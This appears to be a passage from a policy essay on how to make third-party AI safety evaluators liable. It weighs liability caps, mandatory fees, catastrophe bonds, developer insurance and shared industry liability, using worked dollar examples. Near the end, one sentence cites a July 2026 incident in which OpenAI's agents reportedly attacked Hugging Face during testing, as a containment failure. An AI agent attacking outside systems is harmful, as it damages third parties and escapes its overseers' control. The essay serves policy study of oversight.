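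Her last objection is that a start-up with no reputation to lose may find it profitable to issue flattering certificates. This seems to be an argument for liability, since Coffee wanted damages because reputation had proved too weak to discipline gatekeepers. The objection is stronger if it adds that new firms are often unable to pay damages. Strict liability therefore needs a capital requirement, which would keep some of them out of a market that Brundage and colleagues want to grow quickly.

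Langenbucher would instead require AI gatekeepers to publish their general testing methods, while giving each client only a short certificate or score. She would also require them to be accredited and independent of their clients. She points out that the United States after Enron and Germany after Wirecard both relied on structural reform and did not make auditors strictly liable to investors. Her proposals would make a liability rule easier to apply, because published methods would show what a pass covers, but they would not by themselves compensate the logistics company.

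### What current laws and bills provide

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to have their systems checked by notified bodies, as PIP's implants were. Article 31(9) requires these bodies to carry appropriate insurance, but it is unclear whether the insurance must cover claims by outsiders or only claims by the developer that hired them. Langenbucher thinks the second reading is more likely. The EU's product liability rules now treat software makers as manufacturers, but not the bodies that certify software. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered gatekeepers either. Victims therefore have to rely on each country's general law of negligence and other wrongs.

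The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would make a licensed evaluator immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not obtain documents from the evaluator until the court had dealt with any motion to dismiss.

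The exception does not cover property damage. An evaluator that knowingly passed a dangerous model would owe nothing if the model then caused $2 billion in damage to computer systems and injured nobody. Acquiescence would not raise its chance of paying damages, so no multiple of its fees could deter the evaluator from acquiescing. The immunity also seems to protect evaluators only in large disasters. The logistics company's $40 million loss is below the bill's $1 billion threshold, so an ordinary negligence claim against the evaluator would apparently remain possible.

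A separate provision requires a wider group of developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety plans. That auditor does not need a licence, and only licensed evaluators get the immunity. One firm could therefore be immune for its assessment of a model and liable in the ordinary way for its audit of that model's developer.

The July bill removes damages but keeps a severe penalty in the duty to revoke licences, which applies even if the evaluator was not careless. An evaluator with ten clients each paying $1 million a year would lose $10 million in annual revenue if it lost its licence. That equals its liability cap for a single client if the cap is ten times the annual fee. Revocation also threatens a firm with no assets apart from its business. But it compensates nobody, and a regulator may be reluctant to use it while few other evaluators can take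 over the work.

The July bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a section-by-section summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. Like Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. Anyone drafting a liability rule to accompany the revision should check whether it keeps the July bill's immunity, which would directly conflict with such a rule. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies, and a rule for private gatekeepers would not cover them.

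Developers may hire auditors before Congress settles the auditors' liability. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unless a statute changes the rules, the auditors' contracts and state law will determine what they owe if they miss something.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They add that these protections should not leave a "liability gap". The July immunity does poorly on that last condition, because it leaves property owners with no claim against even a dishonest evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the regulator that Congress created for company auditors after Enron. They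 urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. That decision also matters for a cap set at a multiple of fees, because the cap does little to make liability insurable if insurers may refuse to cover AI at all.

A safe harbour that excused every evaluator that followed best practice would amount to a negligence rule. A legislature that wanted strict liability could instead hold every evaluator liable for listed incidents, but cap liability only for those that had followed best practice. In the example, a careful evaluator would owe the logistics company $10 million, while one that had skipped the standard tests could owe the full $40 million.

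## Changing the rule when the fee is tiny beside the harm

The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026). Suppose an evaluator with $20 million in assets charges a developer $1 million a year and passes a model that later causes a loss of that size. Refusing to pass the model would again have put three years of fees at risk. For illustration, assume that an evaluator that works honestly has a 0.1 percent chance of having to pay damages, and that giving in to the developer raises that chance by 3 percentage points.

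With a cap of ten times the fee, giving in costs this evaluator $300,000 on average and protects $3 million of business. It would refuse only if it had more than $100 million at stake. It also takes too little care. The $50,000 test that lowers the chance of failure by one in 10,000 is still worth $1 million to society, but it pays for itself only if the evaluator has $500 million at stake.

Raising the multiple does little, because the evaluator cannot lose more than its $20 million. With liability at that limit, acquiescence costs it $600,000 and the test saves it $2,000, so a drafter has to change something besides the multiple.

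### A minimum sum

The simplest change is to set the cap at ten times the fee or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. Greece's cap on auditors had this form, with a judge's pay as the fixed amount. A minimum cap also makes evaluators that charge nothing liable, and it removes the incentive to disguise a fee as credits or access.

With a minimum cap of $120 million, acquiescence would cost the evaluator $3.6 million on paper, enough to deter it. An honest evaluator would expect to pay $120,000 a year, less than its $200,000 profit. It could also raise its fee to as much as $12 million without raising its cap, because ten times the fee would still not exceed the minimum.

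But the evaluator has only $20 million, so in practice acquiescing still costs it $600,000. The minimum works only if the law also requires the evaluator to hold $120 million in capital, or to find someone else with money at stake who will monitor it. Few evaluators could meet the capital requirement, and even METR's recent fundraising would not have covered it.

The evaluator could afford a minimum that matched its existing $20 million, but that minimum would be too high for small jobs. If a specialist charged $20,000 for one narrow test and faced the same 0.1 percent chance of a payout, its expected damages would equal its entire fee. The statute could reduce this problem by setting a different minimum for each kind of approval, with the highest for verdicts on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

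### A cap based on the developer's size

The cap could instead depend on the developer's revenue, as in a bill included in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020). Congress created the commission to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks. The bill would let users sue a company that sold insecure software or devices, with damages capped at 15 percent of the company's revenue in the previous year. The commission's staff wrote the bill, and the commissioners did not approve it. It also would not impose strict liability, because a company that released a security patch within 90 days of learning about a flaw would owe nothing.

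The Solarium bill bases its cap on the defendant's own revenue, which would be a poor base for an evaluator. If the evaluator has ten clients paying $1 million each, 15 percent of its revenue is $1.5 million, far less than the $10 million that ten times a single fee would allow. A cap based on the developer's revenue could be much larger. For a developer with annual revenue of $12 billion, 1 percent would be $120 million.

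A developer's revenue may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. If the cap were tied to revenue, a new company could build a very capable model before selling anything, and its evaluator's cap would be close to zero. Meanwhile, the evaluator of a harmless product could face an enormous cap because the developer was a large company, even if AI was a minor part of its business.

Spending on the model is a better measure, since a serious frontier model always costs money to build. If a developer spent $600 million on a model, a cap of 20 percent would also come to $120 million. The regulator would have to decide how much of the spending on shared research and rented computing to count toward each model. The percentage would also need regular review, because cheaper training would lower the cap without making the models any safer.

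Neither base gives the evaluator more money to lose, so the result in the example is the same as with a $120 million minimum. A cap tied to the developer also doesn't grow with the business the evaluator is tempted to protect. An evaluator that charged $5 million would have $15 million of business to protect, and a $120 million cap would no longer deter it even if it could pay. The statute should therefore keep the fee multiple and apply whichever figure is larger.

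Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, found a different fault in the Solarium bill, which does not specify whether its 15 percent limit applies to each plaintiff or to all of them together. If 425 large companies used the same software and each could recover up to 15 percent of the developer's revenue, the total could reach 6,375 percent of that revenue. If the limit covers all claims together, victims have to rush to sue before other claims use it up.

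The second problem affects any cap on evaluators, including Coffee's. If 1,000 companies each lost $10 million, the first two to win judgments could take the evaluator's entire $20 million. Sharing it equally would give each company $20,000. Ordinary consolidation of federal lawsuits would not divide the money this way, because the judge handling the combined cases controls only the stages before trial. Musser suggests letting the defendant convert the claims into a mandatory class action, in which a court divides a limited fund among all the victims and nobody can opt out to sue separately. A statute that caps an evaluator's liability should include such a procedure.

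### Higher mandatory fees

If the fee is too small, the law could require developers to pay more. At a multiple of ten, a mandatory fee of $12 million would produce a cap of $120 million.

That would make acquiescence more tempting. The evaluator would have $36 million of business to protect, while acquiescing would cost it $3.6 million on paper and $600,000 in practice if it had $20 million in assets. Saving the extra money would help only slowly. If all ten clients paid an extra $1 million a year and the evaluator saved it all, it would take ten years to accumulate another $100 million.

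A mandatory fee works much better if the developer cannot take it away. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign a licensed evaluator to each model by lottery. An evaluator that refused to pass a model would still receive other assignments. If this reduced the business at risk from three years of fees to half a year's, refusing would cost the evaluator $500,000, compared with an expected cost of $600,000 for giving in. The evaluator's existing assets would then be enough to deter it from doing so, though only by a margin of $100,000. The law would also have to guarantee evaluators access to models, so that developers could not retaliate by withholding it.

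A higher fee alone does not make the evaluator more careful, because running a $50,000 test still gains it only $2,000. The regulator would have to specify the tests that the fee pays for. An extra $1 million could buy 20 such tests, but the regulator would need to know which ones were worth running.

Developers would pay the fee and pass some of it on to their customers. The largest could easily afford it, but a university laboratory or a start-up might give up a project instead. Setting the fee as a share of spending on the model would spare most of these smaller developers.

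### Catastrophe bonds

An evaluator that lacks capital could borrow it. *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (Cunningham, 2007) describes how audit firms might do this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers had used since the mid-1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The paper proposed the bonds as an alternative to capping the damages auditors pay, which supporters had defended by arguing that auditors could not buy enough insurance.

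In the article's example, the audit firm Deloitte sets up a separate company in Bermuda, and investors put $250 million into it for a year. The company holds the money in safe securities and pays investors 7 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate. The extra $17.5 million in interest is in effect Deloitte's insurance premium. If Deloitte loses or settles a single audit lawsuit for more than $500 million, its existing insurance arrangements cover the first $500 million and investors cover the excess until their money runs out. If nothing happens, investors get their $250 million back.

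This trigger could tempt Deloitte to settle too generously, because investors would pay. The bond could instead pay when all American audit firms together owed more than $2 billion in a year, a total Deloitte could not easily influence. But then Deloitte might lose a $700 million lawsuit in an otherwise quiet year and receive nothing.

Cunningham expected investors to demand details of each firm's past lawsuits and to charge riskier firms more. Investors could then discipline audit firms in a way that insurance inside the firm does not. The lawyer Jim Peterson dismissed the idea, but the trade publication Artemis said in *On catastrophe bonds and their potential wider applications* that investors might be tempted by a very large risk that rarely causes a loss. Similar bonds now exist for cyberattacks, as Johansmeyer notes in *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance*.

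The AI evaluator would need a bond of $100 million on top of its own $20 million. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes such bonds for developers, estimates that they would cost 10 to 14 percent of the investors' money each year. The evaluator would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year, or $1 million to $1.4 million for each of its ten clients, so its fees would at least double. If all ten models had the same 0.1 percent chance of causing a payout, investors would expect to lose only about $1 million a year, and the rest of the price would compensate them for uncertainty.

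The bond would give victims up to $120 million, six times what they could collect from the evaluator alone. It wouldn't directly make acquiescence more expensive for the evaluator, because investors would bear the additional loss. The deterrent would be the risk that investors refuse to renew the bond. Suppose the evaluator would have to close without a bond and would lose three years of fees from all ten clients, or $30 million before subtracting the bond's cost. Acquiescence would then be unprofitable if it raised the chance of refusal by at least 8 percentage points.

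Investors probably could not detect acquiescence that often, because AI evaluators have hardly any history of lawsuits to examine. For developers' bonds, AI Frontiers proposes a safety index that would draw on the methods of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Investors could not easily use such an index to judge the evaluators themselves, so they would have to pay for their own inspections.

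The bond also leads to far too little care. The $50,000 test would save investors only $10,000 and the evaluator $2,000. Even the largest initial market that AI Frontiers considers plausible, $350 million to $500 million for five major developers together, would barely reach the amount needed to make this one test worthwhile.

### Making the developer pay the rest

The last option leaves the evaluator's cap at $10 million and makes the developer liable for everything above it. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for some very dangerous activities.

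A developer with $10 billion to lose would want the test that its evaluator had no reason to run, because it would gain $1 million from it. It would also have much less use for a flattering report, which would not protect it from paying. At this level of harm, liability could give the richest developers a reason to have such tests done, while no realistic cap on an evaluator's liability could give the evaluator a reason to run them. But smaller developers could not pay $10 billion, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe a hundred times larger.

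The original FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own verifiers. In July 2026 Weil proposed requiring them to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay claims, so it would hire evaluators or use its own specialists to assess it. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

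The history of product testing supports this arrangement. Fire insurers backed the certifier now called Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894, because they needed to know which electrical equipment could set fire to the buildings they covered. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI model can harm people who never bought it, so customer demand is a weaker check. Cunningham also discusses a similar scheme for audits, in which companies would insure their accounts and the insurers would hire the auditors.

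Suppose the developer in the example must carry $500 million of insurance. If the insurer relies on a dishonest pass, its expected claims rise by $15 million, so it has a strong reason to replace an evaluator that gives in to the developer. The evaluator no longer depends on the developer for its fee. The test costs $50,000 and saves the insurer the same amount, so the insurer has some reason to require it.

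None of this works unless the developer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report that treated insurance as useful on its own. An insurer covers what its customer owes, so it pays nothing if the developer owes victims nothing. Trout adds that strict liability would make insurers concentrate on reducing harm, whereas under a negligence rule they may do better by paying for good lawyers.

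### Losses too large for the insurer

Weil concedes that, for extreme risks, an insurer is in no better position than a paid auditor. In the earlier catastrophe example, a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected harm of $100 million, but an insurer that owes at most $500 million expects to pay only $50,000. It would charge little for the risk and spend little on reducing it. So Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of these risks.

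One way to cover the shortfall is to make developers share the cost. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the operator of every licensed nuclear reactor contributes after a serious accident at any one of them. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, each in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and revenue.

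Suppose the responsible developer can pay $3.5 billion and its insurer pays $500 million. Four other developers would have to pay the remaining $6 billion, an average of $1.5 billion each. Together they would gain $600,000 from the $50,000 test, so they would have good reason to press their rival to run it. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this. The responsible developer's incentive is still limited by how much it can lose, so the scheme depends on whether competitors can see enough of each other's work to notice carelessness.

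Sharing the cost could also make developers more careless. To prevent this, Friedman would normally make the other developers pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own assets. But bankrupting a developer might interrupt valuable safety work or transfer its technology to a less careful owner. The law could allow exceptions and treat the other developers' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

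Musser doubts that the nuclear model suits software, because the industry is so varied that dividing the bill among companies would be nearly impossible. The objection is weaker for frontier AI, which has only a few developers, although they would certainly fight over any formula for riskiness. It would be much stronger if the law covered every company that adapts or sells a model.

A public backstop could cover losses above what the industry can pay. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a possible structure in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. A $10 billion loss would fall within the first two layers and cost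 taxpayers nothing. The risk is that a government guarantee becomes a subsidy, as critics say has happened with American terrorism insurance.

The government could charge for its guarantee. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that developers pay compulsory fees based on experts' judgments of how risky each developer is. Some of the experts would work for those developers, so the scheme would use a survey method designed to reward honest answers.

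The remaining remedy would penalise developers before a catastrophe happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to account for disasters whose victims could not be fully compensated. Suppose a careless practice leads to 20 lawsuits over near misses for every $10 billion catastrophe, and victims of the catastrophe could collect only $4 billion. Adding $300 million to the damages in each of the 20 lawsuits would, on average, make the developer pay the missing $6 billion.

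Of the three remaining remedies, only this one puts the full expected cost on the careless developer itself without waiting for the disaster. Its weakness is the number 20, because a court would have to estimate how often an incident like the one in the case turns into a catastrophe, with no record of such catastrophes to consult. If the right number were 200, the extra damages should be $30 million.

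Weil also argues that the insured risks and the extreme ones call for largely the same precautions, such as better containment of models during tests. An example is the failures in the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This overlap is a good reason to expect some benefit beyond the insured amount. But it does not apply to a test that looks only for a rare and catastrophic ability, because such a test would hardly change the ordinary claims an insurer pays.

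### Whether insurers can price and supply the cover

Critics of the insurance plan object that nobody can price a risk without a record of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records, and that they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. Their estimate was roughly right, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was far too low.

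But reactors changed slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Weil proposes annual policies with a new assessment after each major change, which would help. If insurers still could not tell careful developers from careless ones, they might base premiums on size alone. Trout defends even this crude pricing because it makes rapid expansion more expensive. But a developer would get no discount for running the $50,000 test, so the pricing would do more to limit how much AI a company deploys than to make the company work carefully.

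The more immediate difficulty is the availability of insurance. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. One reason cover is limited is that insurance depends on losses mostly happening separately, and a single fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders at once.

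Weil attributes part of the shortage to weak demand, because a developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. A legal requirement to insure would raise demand but would not guarantee that anyone would sell $500 million of cover. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes as sceptics of the worry, expect a specialised market to grow as it did for cyber risks, though that market took about 20 years to mature.

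If the cover did not exist, developers might insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would remove the independent check that makes the plan attractive. Trout prefers a mutual insurer that the developers own together, so that no single developer controls it. If they refused to form one, the government could require insurers to pool their money and offer the cover jointly. A legislature could also start with the amount of cover developers can already buy and raise it on a fixed schedule.

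### The repairs compared

The table applies each repair to the same evaluator and the same $10 billion harm. "The test" is the $50,000 test, which is worth $1 million to society.

| Repair | Acquiescence | Care | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sum of $120 million | Not deterred, because the evaluator has only $20 million | The test saves the evaluator $2,000 | Severe if the law requires matching capital, especially for small and unpaid evaluators |
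| Cap based on the developer's revenue or spending | Same as for the minimum sum | Same as for the minimum sum | Same, with less pressure on evaluators of small developers |
| Higher fee, evaluator chosen by the developer | More tempting than before | No change unless the regulator prescribes tests | Evaluators stay, but some small developers leave |
| Higher fee, evaluator assigned by lottery | Narrowly deterred | No change unless the regulator prescribes tests | Evaluators stay, but some small developers leave |
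| Catastrophe bond of $100 million | Deterred only if investors can detect it | The test saves investors $10,000 and the evaluator $2,000 | Fees at least double, and evaluators without a bond may close |
| Developer liable, with $500 million of insurance | Deterred if the insurer chooses the evaluator | The test saves the insurer $50,000, and the developer more if it can pay | Evaluators stay, but developers without cover may have to stop |

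The two arrangements that deter acquiescence most cheaply both take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. They can be combined with a modest minimum, such as $20 million, for evaluators that can afford it. Only developer liability puts enough money at stake to motivate care, and for the largest harms, other developers or the government would have to help.

Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect its verifiers to insurance. The immunity that the July version gave licensed evaluators would then do less harm, because the developer would still owe victims compensation and its insurer would choose the evaluator. But the amendment should let the insurer sue an evaluator that knowingly gave it a false report. Otherwise, the insurer could dismiss a dishonest evaluator but not recover the claims it had paid because of the false report.
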